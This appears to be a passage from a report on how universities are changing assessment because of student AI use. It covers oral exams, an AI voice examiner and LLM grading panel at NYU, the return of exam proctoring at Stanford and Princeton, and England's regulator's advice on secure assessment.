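The researchers had planned to compare everyone who took an oral with everyone who did not, and found little difference. They then separated the students by examiner. Even the students examined by the lecturer did not improve significantly more than those who had no oral (p = 0.13), and choosing a comparison after seeing the data makes a chance result more likely. Delson and colleagues called the work exploratory and asked for a larger trial. For a big course, the 3% gain among students examined by an assistant is more relevant, because assistants examined 88% of the students in the six classes studied that term.

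The circuits course split 61 students at random into two groups. One defended a take-home test orally early in the term, and the other defended a later test. The early group averaged 64 in the final exam and the late group 57, a difference that was not statistically significant. The early group had also scored five points higher on a written test before anyone took an oral. Because every student took an oral, the trial could test only whether timing mattered.

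Kim, Pilegard and Lubarda found in *Midterm oral exams add value as a predictor* that midterm orals helped predict results in the final written exam. This is some evidence that the orals measure something relevant, but an exam can predict results without improving learning.

In one class of about 300, San Diego eventually offered oral exams only to the 26% who had failed a first written test. Of those students, 93% said the oral made them more aware of where they were struggling. This uses limited staff time sensibly, but it is closer to tutoring than to a check on coursework, because a student who passes with a chatbot's help never has to take the oral.

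### Do orals catch cheats?

There is much less evidence on cheating. Delson and colleagues saw no sign that students had passed on the questions, because those examined on the second day still made mistakes. In an earlier term, assistants suspected two students of cheating, and both dropped the class before a second oral exam with the lecturer. The trial class ran in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so neither observation shows how well oral exams detect work written by a chatbot.

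*Leveraging Oral Assessments to Enhance Learning and Integrity in Teaching Data Analytics* (2024) describes oral assessments added to project work and acknowledges that they cannot completely prevent cheating. As with a misconduct viva, a student can prepare by studying an essay she did not write, though she learns some of the material by doing so. A successful defence is therefore better evidence that a student understands the work than that she wrote it.

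Researchers could test this directly by asking some students to defend their own essays and others to defend a chatbot's essay after an evening's preparation, without telling the examiners which was which. None of the San Diego studies did this.

### Whether examiners agree

The clearest evidence for structuring oral exams comes from medical and health education, where reliability has been about 0.7 to 0.8 for structured exams and 0.3 to 0.5 for unstructured ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews oral exams in computing, including courses where assistants examined hundreds of students, and also concludes that consistency depends on scripting.

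Training may help. San Diego's assistants watched five short videos, practised in mock exams and observed the lecturer's oral exams. Lecturers also reviewed recordings of the assistants' exams. Fewer than 2% of students rated their examiner poorly on respect or fairness. These ratings do not measure whether two examiners would have given the same mark. A department can find that out only by having both mark the same recordings.

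### Anxiety, accent, disability and gender

Students often expect oral exams to be more stressful than they turn out to be. Before their first one at San Diego, 56% of students expected excessive stress. Afterwards, 24% said the orals had caused it, while 62% said written exams had. But the orals counted for at most 15% of the grade in most classes, so students had less to lose.

Women expected more stress from oral exams than men did (64% against 46%), and students whose parents had not been to university expected more than those whose parents had. Both groups also found written exams more stressful than other students did, which suggests that the oral format was not the main cause. Students with limited English feared the oral in particular before taking it, but the gap between them and fluent speakers disappeared afterwards.

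These surveys measured stress, not marks, so they cannot show whether examiners treated any group unfairly. Bias is a real risk because oral examiners can hear a student's accent and see who is speaking, unlike markers reading anonymous essays. One of San Diego's training videos taught assistants to question assumptions, such as that a student who hesitates has not studied.

Oral exams can help or disadvantage students with disabilities. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that marking fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. But Baghdadchi and colleagues cite a study in which students with disabilities were more likely to prefer oral exams to written ones. A university would do better to offer each student a suitable format than to assume that one format is fairer for everyone.

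Removing fluency from the rubric solves only part of the problem. In *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, Wright and Ji (2026) point out that students still have to speak to show what they know, and that some have had far more practice at academic discussion. They want universities to teach students speaking skills before examining them orally.

### An AI examiner at New York University

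Panos Ipeirotis teaches a course on managing AI products at New York University's Stern School of Business. His students handed in thoughtful project reports, but when he questioned them in class, many could not explain any of their decisions. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe final exams that an AI voice agent conducted for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

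Students took the exam at home, at any time in a nine-day window, and filmed themselves. The agent checked who they were, asked about their project and then discussed a business case from the course. The average exam lasted 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second.

Grading cost US$10.30 for the whole class in autumn and about $35 in spring. Ipeirotis and Rizakos compare this with about $750 for two human graders, which makes the autumn exam 73 times cheaper. Including one month's subscription to the voice software, at $99, it was about seven times cheaper. They estimate a similar ratio for 1,000 students, at roughly $3,400 against $25,000 for human graders. Writing a new exam and rubric took another four to eight hours.

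Three AI models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-5) graded each transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. They then read one another's marks and reasons and could revise their own, and Claude combined the results into a final grade. The share of scores on which all three agreed exactly rose from 29% before this exchange to 74% after it in autumn, and from 49% to 86% in spring. Gemini's marks remained the highest overall.

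Agreement reached this way is weaker evidence than agreement between examiners who have not seen each other's marks. The course sends an exam to a human when the three models still disagree by more than a set amount, which happened with one of the 37 spring students. This rule would not catch a mistake that all three models made.

The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were close to Gemini's, but he accepted most of the other models' stricter scores after reading their evidence. He may have been persuaded by good reasons or just by a confident argument. Ipeirotis and Rizakos call the comparison informal and say that experts who have not seen the AI's marks still need to check the grades.

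### What went wrong

The first version had several faults:

- It often asked two or more questions at once. A program that checked each question before the student heard it cut the rate from 31% of turns to 11%.
- When students asked it to repeat a question, it reworded it, which sometimes changed the meaning.
- It treated five seconds of silence as a possible dropped call and interrupted students who were thinking. Raising the limit to 15 seconds did not solve this.
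- It did not choose cases at random when told to. In the first week it chose the same one in six of seven exams, so later students could have guessed what was coming. Ordinary computer code made the choice in spring.
- It spoke in a voice cloned from a professor's conference talk, which students found aggressive. One asked the designers to "make it less mean".

Students' opinions of the exam improved after the fixes. The share who found the questions clear rose from 33% to 78%, and the share who found the exam more stressful than a written one fell from 83% to 63%. About two-thirds in each term agreed that it had tested their actual understanding. But when asked to compare it with a written exam, 50% in autumn and 41% in spring said it had measured their understanding less well, and only about a fifth said better. In spring, just over half still preferred written exams.

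### Objections to AI examiners

The most serious objection is that a student at home could wear an earpiece while a second AI listens to the questions and supplies the answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that they cannot fully prevent this, and that a fluent student repeating the answers would not stand out on video or in the transcript. They argue that cheating is still harder in the exam than in unsupervised written work. That is probably true, but the exam would not count as a secure task at Sydney, where such tasks require students to attend in person. Bar-Ilan's version is safer because students take it in a recorded room.

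They are less worried about rehearsed answers, because follow-up questions soon take a student beyond a script. A student who has practised enough to answer any of them has learned the material. However, more students complained in spring that these questions made the exam unfair, because its difficulty varied from person to person. Only two students asked for a new grade, both in autumn, and neither got one.

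An AI examiner also removes contact with staff. Half of the San Diego respondents said that orals had made them more comfortable asking staff for help. In Fortune (2026), Clay Shirky, NYU's vice provost for AI, describes instructors who want to look students in the eye and ask whether they know the material. They cannot do this when a voice agent runs the exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept this loss and claim only that an AI oral is better than no oral, which they consider the realistic alternative in most courses. A lecturer could also hold a supervised written exam, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos think it would work poorly for open-ended questions about each student's project.

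Some students feared that the software would not understand their accents, but one international student said afterwards that putting thoughts into English under pressure was harder. Students with anxiety sometimes found the AI less stressful than typical exams. Ipeirotis and Rizakos want universities to offer an ungraded practice run, adjustable pacing and a text version before using the system more widely. They have not tested whether marks are fair across different groups. The system also sends recordings and transcripts to several companies, so students need to know who will hold this data.

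NYU Stern now offers the spoken exam system as a service. The software, rather than the agent, now sets the topics before the call. Each exam is recorded, and staff can check the recording.

### Business schools and English universities

European business schools have returned to human examiners and are also trying AI. In September 2026, the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs the GMAT admission test, published interviews with ten deans. According to ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams*, Nova School of Business and Economics in Portugal has lengthened its thesis defenses. Frankfurt School of Finance and Management is bringing back oral exams and final presentations. INSEAD is developing case studies in which students question an AI version of the main character, so that their questions show how well they understand the case.

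Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reported that deans were trying pen-and-paper assessment as well as oral defences. HEC Paris, for example, tests basic knowledge on paper without AI and sets other exercises to see how well students use it.

Pedro Oliveira, Nova's dean, says that if AI wrote a thesis, it "will be obvious in 30 seconds". That may be true when the student has barely read the thesis, but the deans' interviews include no test of the claim.

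In England, the Office for Students, the higher education regulator, has recommended more secure assessment without AI, including vivas and presentations. Wright and Ji found that teaching had not always kept up with changes in assessment. Marion Heron of the University of Surrey told them that departments were assessing students' speaking without teaching it, and Hannah Lavery of the Open University warned against making an oral assessment an isolated, high-stakes event. One master's programme at Manchester spreads the discussion over time. Each student has about five hours of discussion with a supervisor, who keeps a log, and the student's responses count towards the assessment.

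## Supervised exams return in the United States and Britain, 2026

Supervised written exams take less staff time than oral exams because one invigilator can watch dozens of students. In 2026 the American universities Stanford and Princeton dropped rules that for more than a century had kept staff from supervising exams. In November the Office for Students (OfS), England's higher education regulator, urged universities to make much more use of assessment without AI. Some British universities had already divided their assessments into supervised and unsupervised work.

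### Stanford's honour code and the proctoring pilot

Stanford students wrote the university's honour code in 1921 and promised to hold one another to it. In return, instructors agreed not to take "unusual or unreasonable precautions" against cheating, which ruled out supervising exams.

The system relied on students to report cheating, and very few did. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026), the university recorded 136 violations in 2018-19, of which students reported two. In 2020-21, when most teaching was online because of the pandemic, it recorded 393, and students reported none. The newspaper also says a committee found that students reported cheating "at a high rate", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless it refers to informal complaints. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a senior lecturer in chemistry, told the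 paper that students had come to her very upset after seeing someone cheat in an exam. In a large class they often did not know the person's name or did not want to be a witness, so she could do nothing.

In 2023, the Undergraduate Senate rejected a revised code that would have set up a study of proctoring. The Faculty Senate then voted to allow proctoring without the students' agreement, and the student senators accepted the study instead.

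A working group of staff and students began the proctoring pilot in 2024, and Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) summarises the findings. Instructors reported that proctoring helped them judge what students had learned, made the rules on integrity clearer and reduced students' frustration. Poehlmann, who co-chairs the group, said the old system placed an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. A physics professor added that students now arrived at exams expecting supervision. These are the opinions of people involved in the change, and the announcement gives no cheating rate or comparison of scores with and without a proctor.

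By April 2026, Stanford University's undergraduate and graduate student bodies had approved proctoring, and on 23 April the Faculty Senate voted for it unanimously. *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring & the Adoption of a Proctoring Bylaw* (2026) explains that instructors have been allowed, but not required, to proctor in-person exams since 1 September. The working group did not want a mandate because courses differ so much. The bylaw recommends that departments handle proctoring the same way in all sections of a course, so that students sit the same exam under the same conditions.

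### Princeton's proctors as witnesses

Princeton students had taken exams without proctors since 1893, under a code that required them to report any cheating they saw. On 11 May 2026 the faculty voted, with one member against, to proctor all in-class exams from 1 July (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*).

Michael Gordin, the dean of the college, wrote the proposal. He said that students and faculty had asked for the change because of "their perception that cheating on in-class exams has become widespread". His memo, quoted in WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns*, gives three reasons why the old system no longer worked:

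- AI had made it much easier to gain an unfair advantage.
- Students could use it on a small device, which classmates were less likely to notice.
- Students were afraid to report others openly in case people shamed them on social media or published their personal details. They sent anonymous reports instead, which the university found hard to investigate.

In a 2025 survey by The Daily Princetonian, the student newspaper, 44.6% of final-year students said they had known of a violation and not reported it. This is good evidence that many students did not report violations, but many of them may have known about the same one, so the figure is a weak guide to how many students cheated.

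A member of the student government surveyed 806 students about proctoring and found 50.1% in favour and 44.9% against. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on that five-point lead would be nearly seven points.

Under the new rule, a proctor does not interrupt a student suspected of cheating, so a student who is wrongly suspected can finish the exam undisturbed. The proctor notes what happened, reports it to the student-run Honor Committee and testifies if called. This gives the committee a witness it can question, which an anonymous report does not. The committee still decides the case, and students have the same protections and rights of appeal as before.

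Several alumni objected to the rule. One thought it implied that Princeton expected its students to cheat and lie about it. Peter Turchi, a former professor of aerospace engineering, recalled giving large classes open-book exams so that nobody gained by looking at notes in secret. That worked when the notes contained formulas but not solutions. A chatbot can solve the problems, so an open-book exam now also needs someone to keep phones out of the room.

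### What AI changed, and what it did not

Students were reluctant to report one another long before ChatGPT. That reluctance ended Stanford's first attempt at an honour system in the 1890s, and both sets of Stanford figures predate ChatGPT's release. Social media has made speaking up riskier, but this also began before students had AI. Proctoring would have been a reasonable remedy at either university even without chatbots.

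Phones caused a separate problem, because they let students cheat silently and without passing notes. Students could already search the web or message a friend on their phones, but an AI chatbot can answer an unfamiliar question from a photograph of it.

At Stanford, AI mattered more for work outside the exam room. Kathryn Stoner, who teaches a course on Russia, told The Stanford Daily that she had replaced a take-home midterm because she worried students would misuse AI. Her students now write with proctoring software that monitors them and restricts what they can do on their computers. Brian Conrad, a mathematics professor in the working group, said grades probably now have to depend far more on timed tests than they did when homework could count for more, which he regrets. He also thinks ChatGPT helped the pilot get through student government by making existing cheating more obvious.

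Supervised exams address chatbot use in coursework only indirectly, by letting lecturers shift marks from coursework to exams. Proctors cannot stop students from using chatbots on essays they write at home.

### The Office for Students report

England's regulator, the OfS, was concerned with coursework from the start. The government had promised to help it examine how AI affected the integrity of assessment. The OfS did the research with Advance HE, a membership body that supports university teaching, and they published the results on 11 November 2026.

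Between June and September, researchers held roundtables, workshops and interviews with more than 300 people and ran an online survey. The participants came from at least 127 institutions and included 91 students or student representatives, according to McVitty (2026) in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*. The report also draws on published research.

In the executive summary of their report, the OfS and Advance HE list these findings on assessment:

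- Students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without showing the knowledge or skills it is meant to test.
- Detectors do not identify AI use consistently and reliably.
- Students are often unsure what they may do, and universities usually cannot establish conclusively whether a student followed the rules.
- Some universities have redesigned their assessments, for example by using more closed-book exams and presentations.

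The study did not measure how many students cheat. Interviewees described classmates who finished assignments in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who worked unaided, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). Those accounts are second-hand, and people who volunteer to discuss AI may have stronger views than most. The University of Reading's blind test is better evidence about marks because it recorded those that AI scripts received. HEPI's surveys and the *Science* study, despite their faults, remain more useful for judging how common cheating is.

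News coverage made the report sound more alarming than it was. Headlines described coursework as almost impossible to assess, but *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* (Rust, 2026) points out that the phrase "close to impossible" came from one survey respondent.

The Office for Students (OfS) concluded that secure assessment "designed to prevent students from using AI" will often be the most effective. It also supports tasks that involve AI and resemble real work, if staff design them carefully enough to measure what students know. Josh Fleming, the OfS's director of strategy and delivery, called for "far greater use ...".

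### What the regulator can enforce

Universities in England must meet the conditions of registration set by the Office for Students (OfS), including condition B4, which covers assessment. Wonkhe's *You can’t hold me to rules you never explained* says the OfS would probably be concerned about a provider that takes no reasonable steps to detect and prevent misconduct, but complains that the condition leaves unclear which uses of AI count as misconduct. The OfS expects universities to detect misconduct but has told them that detectors are unreliable, so a university's safest course is to prevent AI use by changing how it assesses students.

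If the OfS has evidence that a university is not meeting its requirements, it can add conditions to the university's registration, fine it, or suspend its access to grants or student support funding. These powers look easier to use than those of TEQSA, the Australian regulator, but suspending student support funding would hurt the students the rules are meant to protect.

For now the Office for Students (OfS) is mainly offering advice. Its new guidance suggests good practice and does not add a condition of registration. The OfS produced it because research participants wanted to know how existing conditions apply to AI, according to the OfS's *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026). Fleming and Harrison-Graves, who hold senior posts at the OfS and Advance HE, say that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation while the technology is changing quickly.

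### Reactions to the report

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, told Times Higher Education (*Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026) that going back to in-person assessment would be a mistake because it tests students' skills poorly. The Guardian summarised the advice as saying that universities should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations. Rust disputes that summary. He found the word "traditional" only once in the report, in a passage about the University of Melbourne's list of secure formats. He thinks lecturers who hope never to mark coursework again are celebrating too early.

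Rust is right about the text, but Coate's concern is reasonable. A department that needs secure assessment quickly will probably choose the format it already knows how to run, whatever alternatives the regulator lists.

McVitty, who edits Wonkhe, found the conclusions "fairly obvious". She accepts that the regulator had to remind universities that they are responsible for standards. But she says most are developing their plans without a roadmap or much money, and need to know how to change more than what to change.

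The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), a British body that reviews universities' standards, found the same shortage of resources. Its report *The Perfect Storm* (2026) draws on focus groups with students and roundtables with staff. Staff struggled to find rooms for large in-person exams and time for the more individual alternatives. About one in ten of the QAA's own reviews mentioned AI in 2023, and more than half did in 2025. In these reviews, the QAA found two-lane models more often in policy documents than in established practice.

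*Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (Goodman, 2026) reports opposite reactions from two first-year students at Warwick. Aina Saputro, who studies English and creative writing, worried that AI would undermine the effort she put into coursework. Austen Phelan, who studies mathematics, thought AI made coursework "defunct in a way" and exams far more useful. Their subjects may explain much of the difference, since a mathematics degree can rely on exams more easily than a creative writing degree.

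### Bath, the London School of Economics and Glasgow

Three British universities had changed their rules before the OfS reported. One of them, Glasgow, is in Scotland, where the OfS has no authority.

| University | Supervised or checked work | Other work | In use from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath | "Closed lane": a controlled setting without AI | "Open lane": staff assume that students will use AI | 2026/27, fully replacing the old categories |
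| London School of Economics (LSE) | "Observed assessment" somewhere in every degree | No AI, limited AI or full AI, as the department or lecturer decides | 2025/26 |
| Glasgow | In-person, invigilated tasks | Take-home work and other coursework, with conditions that staff explain in advance | 2026/27 |

Bath adopted a traffic-light scheme with categories A, B and C as recently as 2024/25, according to the University of Bath's *The Two-Lane Approach to GenAI Assessment Categorisation* (2023), a page it has since updated. The University of Bath's *Education Quality and Standards Committee (EQSC) Summary Report* (2026) records that in February 2026 the committee confirmed the categories would end that summer. Bath simplified the two lanes it borrowed from the Sydney model. Sydney's secure tasks can include AI under supervision, whereas Fleming and Harrison-Graves describe Bath's closed lane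 as free of AI. Bath's rule is easier for students to remember, but it leaves less room for a supervised test of how well they use a chatbot.

The University of Glasgow made a similar change. It published the two scenarios in May 2026 to clarify its rules and gave staff until the new academic year to adjust their assessments, according to its *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026). Lecturers must still tell students whether and how they should use AI in each task, but for unsupervised work this advice is as hard to enforce as any permission scale.

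The LSE kept its permission scale but now also requires every degree to include some observed assessment, to confirm that students did the work themselves. Its *Staff FAQs on the use of GenAI in teaching, learning and assessment* explains that take-home coursework cannot reliably verify learning. The share of observed assessment at British universities ranges from 25% to 60%.

The LSE's definition of "observed" covers more than supervised work. Exams, vivas and in-class tests count, but so do linked drafts, videos that students record of themselves, and online quizzes with strict time limits. A student can read a chatbot's script to a camera, and a chatbot can write an outline or answer a quiz within seconds. A degree could therefore meet the LSE's requirement without any in-person assessment. The flexible definition helps departments with too few rooms or staff, but it weakens the assurance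 the policy is meant to provide.

The share of marks given to supervised work also matters. A student who averages 70 on unsupervised work and 20 on supervised work finishes with 57.5 if supervised work counts for a quarter of the marks, but with 40, the usual pass mark for a British undergraduate degree, if it counts for 60%.

### Does supervision reduce cheating?

None of these universities has reported an experiment on whether supervision reduces cheating, but the older American surveys allow a rough comparison. In McCabe's, far fewer undergraduates admitted cheating on tests than on written assignments. Supervision could explain the gap, since most university tests are supervised and most assignments are not. The gap could also exist because students can cheat on an essay in more ways than on a test. More than a third of undergraduates still admitted cheating on tests, so supervision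 does not prevent all cheating.

Counts of misconduct cases will not show whether proctoring reduces cheating at Stanford or Princeton. For example, 100 students might cheat in an exam without proctors, and their classmates might report one of them. If proctors deterred half of those students and caught ten of the other 50, recorded cases would rise tenfold even though cheating had halved.

Stanford could learn more by giving similar classes the same questions, assigning proctors to a random half of the rooms, and comparing the scores. Simply comparing proctored and unproctored courses would be misleading, because the new policy lets instructors decide, and those who expect cheating are more likely to ask for a proctor.

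The case for supervision is stronger for AI use than for cheating in general. In a room without phones or an internet connection, a student can still copy a neighbour's answer or hide a page of notes, but neither will give her an essay on a question she has not seen, as a chatbot could. This protection depends on staff being able to spot the devices, a concern Ofqual has already raised about wearable AI.

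Supervision through a student's own computer is weaker, and the British accountancy body ACCA largely abandoned it. The software can also fail. A student in Stoner's course had trouble with it during a midterm and had to write her essay answers by hand, though she said it worked for most of her classmates.

Many British exams are unsupervised. *Widespread use of summative online unsupervised remote (SOUR) examinations* (Newton and Draper, 2025) raised ethical and quality concerns about exams that students take remotely without supervision. These exams are no more secure against AI than a short piece of coursework, so a university that counts them as exams will overestimate how much of its degree is secure.

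### What a timed exam leaves out

A supervised exam can establish who wrote an answer and still be a poor measure of what the student knows. Suppose a history course covers ten topics, and the exam sets one question on each of six topics, from which students choose three. A student who has revised only five topics has a 74% chance of finding at least three of them on the paper, so she can usually avoid the half of the course she did not learn. Her grade is therefore weak evidence that she knows the whole subject.

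Compulsory questions would fix that fault, but students would still lack time to read and redraft. This matters less in courses that certify skill in calculation or diagnosis than in those that certify skill in research.

Exams can also test more than memory, and Rust says it is a mistake to assume that they must be traditional. A lecturer could give history students unfamiliar documents and ask which is least trustworthy, or let them bring handwritten notes. Students could also type on university computers without internet access, which would suit those who write slowly by hand. None of these changes would give students access to a chatbot during the exam.

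### Who gains and who loses from exams

Many disabled students already need special exam arrangements, such as extra time or a separate room. Stanford's central testing centre supervises students approved for particular arrangements. When staff asked how proctoring would work for these students, Poehlmann said it was "a huge ask on faculty right now" and pressed the university to expand the centre faster. If a university bases more of its marks on exams before it has enough rooms, disabled students will face much of the resulting delay.

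Banning AI from exams can also remove a tool that students rely on. A staff member told the QAA that disability advisers encourage dyslexic students to use Grammarly, which can now also write text. Banning Grammarly entirely makes the exam secure, but the university then needs another way to support those students, such as a spellchecker that only corrects words.

Exams make many students anxious, and in the San Diego surveys more students reported excessive stress from written exams than from oral exams. Requiring students to document every stage of their work can also cause anxiety. Staff told the QAA that these students can feel constantly assessed, and some students said the requirement felt like a check for cheating.

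An exam is fairer for other students. Some of the QAA's participants refused to use AI on environmental or ethical grounds, and one feared that students would soon have to use it to do well. A supervised exam puts them on equal terms with classmates who use AI or can pay for a better model. It also protects second-language writers from markers who think their essays are too fluent to be their own, but they have to read and write quickly in English.

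Universities will find it hard to tell whether exams widen the gaps between groups. Suppose second-language students average 62 on essays and 55 in exams, while native speakers average 64 and 61. The gap grows from two points to six. The exam may be penalising students who write more slowly, or AI may have hidden an existing difference in the essays. A university could test these explanations by giving half of each group extra time in a supervised exam. If the gap were smaller among the students given extra time, time pressure would be part of the cause.

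### The case for keeping long essays

Replacing every unsupervised essay with an exam would solve one problem of assessment validity but create another. A history degree is supposed to show that a graduate can find a question worth asking, read sources that contradict one another, and change her mind after weeks of work. If the degree were based entirely on two-hour exams, an employer who took it as evidence of these abilities would be misled, even if nobody had cheated.

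Rust fears that universities, in trying to make their assessments AI-proof, will undo decades of reform. His title refers to formative assessment, which helps students improve while they are still learning. An essay can do this because students can use a lecturer's comments on one draft to write a better one, which a final exam doesn't allow. Students told the QAA they were worried that courses no longer properly taught skills such as essay-writing and referencing because staff expected students to use AI. Dropping essays altogether would further weaken the teaching of these skills.

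Universities could keep essays as ungraded practice, but students with several deadlines tend to put off work that earns no marks. Grading essays fully can also discourage effort. One student described spending a long time on a piece of work, then hearing that a friend had finished in four minutes. If both receive the same mark, the first student has little reason to make the effort again.

Dissertations are the hardest case because they typically make up a quarter of an LSE degree. The school suggests safeguards that would not reduce that weight, such as presentations of the research plan, chapter drafts, research journals, interview transcripts and short oral exams. AI can write a journal or invent a transcript, so the presentations and oral exams offer the best protection. The LSE also allows lecturers to interview up to 10% of students at random about their work. Random interviews could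 deter cheating over many assignments, but most students write only one dissertation, so at least nine in ten would never be interviewed about theirs.

A supervised written test of every student could cost less than oral exams. Each student could bring a printed copy of her essay to an exam room and spend an hour answering unseen questions about it, such as which source she would give up first and how her argument would change without it. All 300 students on a large course could take the test at once, and those who stammer or panic when speaking would not have to answer aloud. Like an oral exam, the test would show that a student understood the argument but not that she had developed it.
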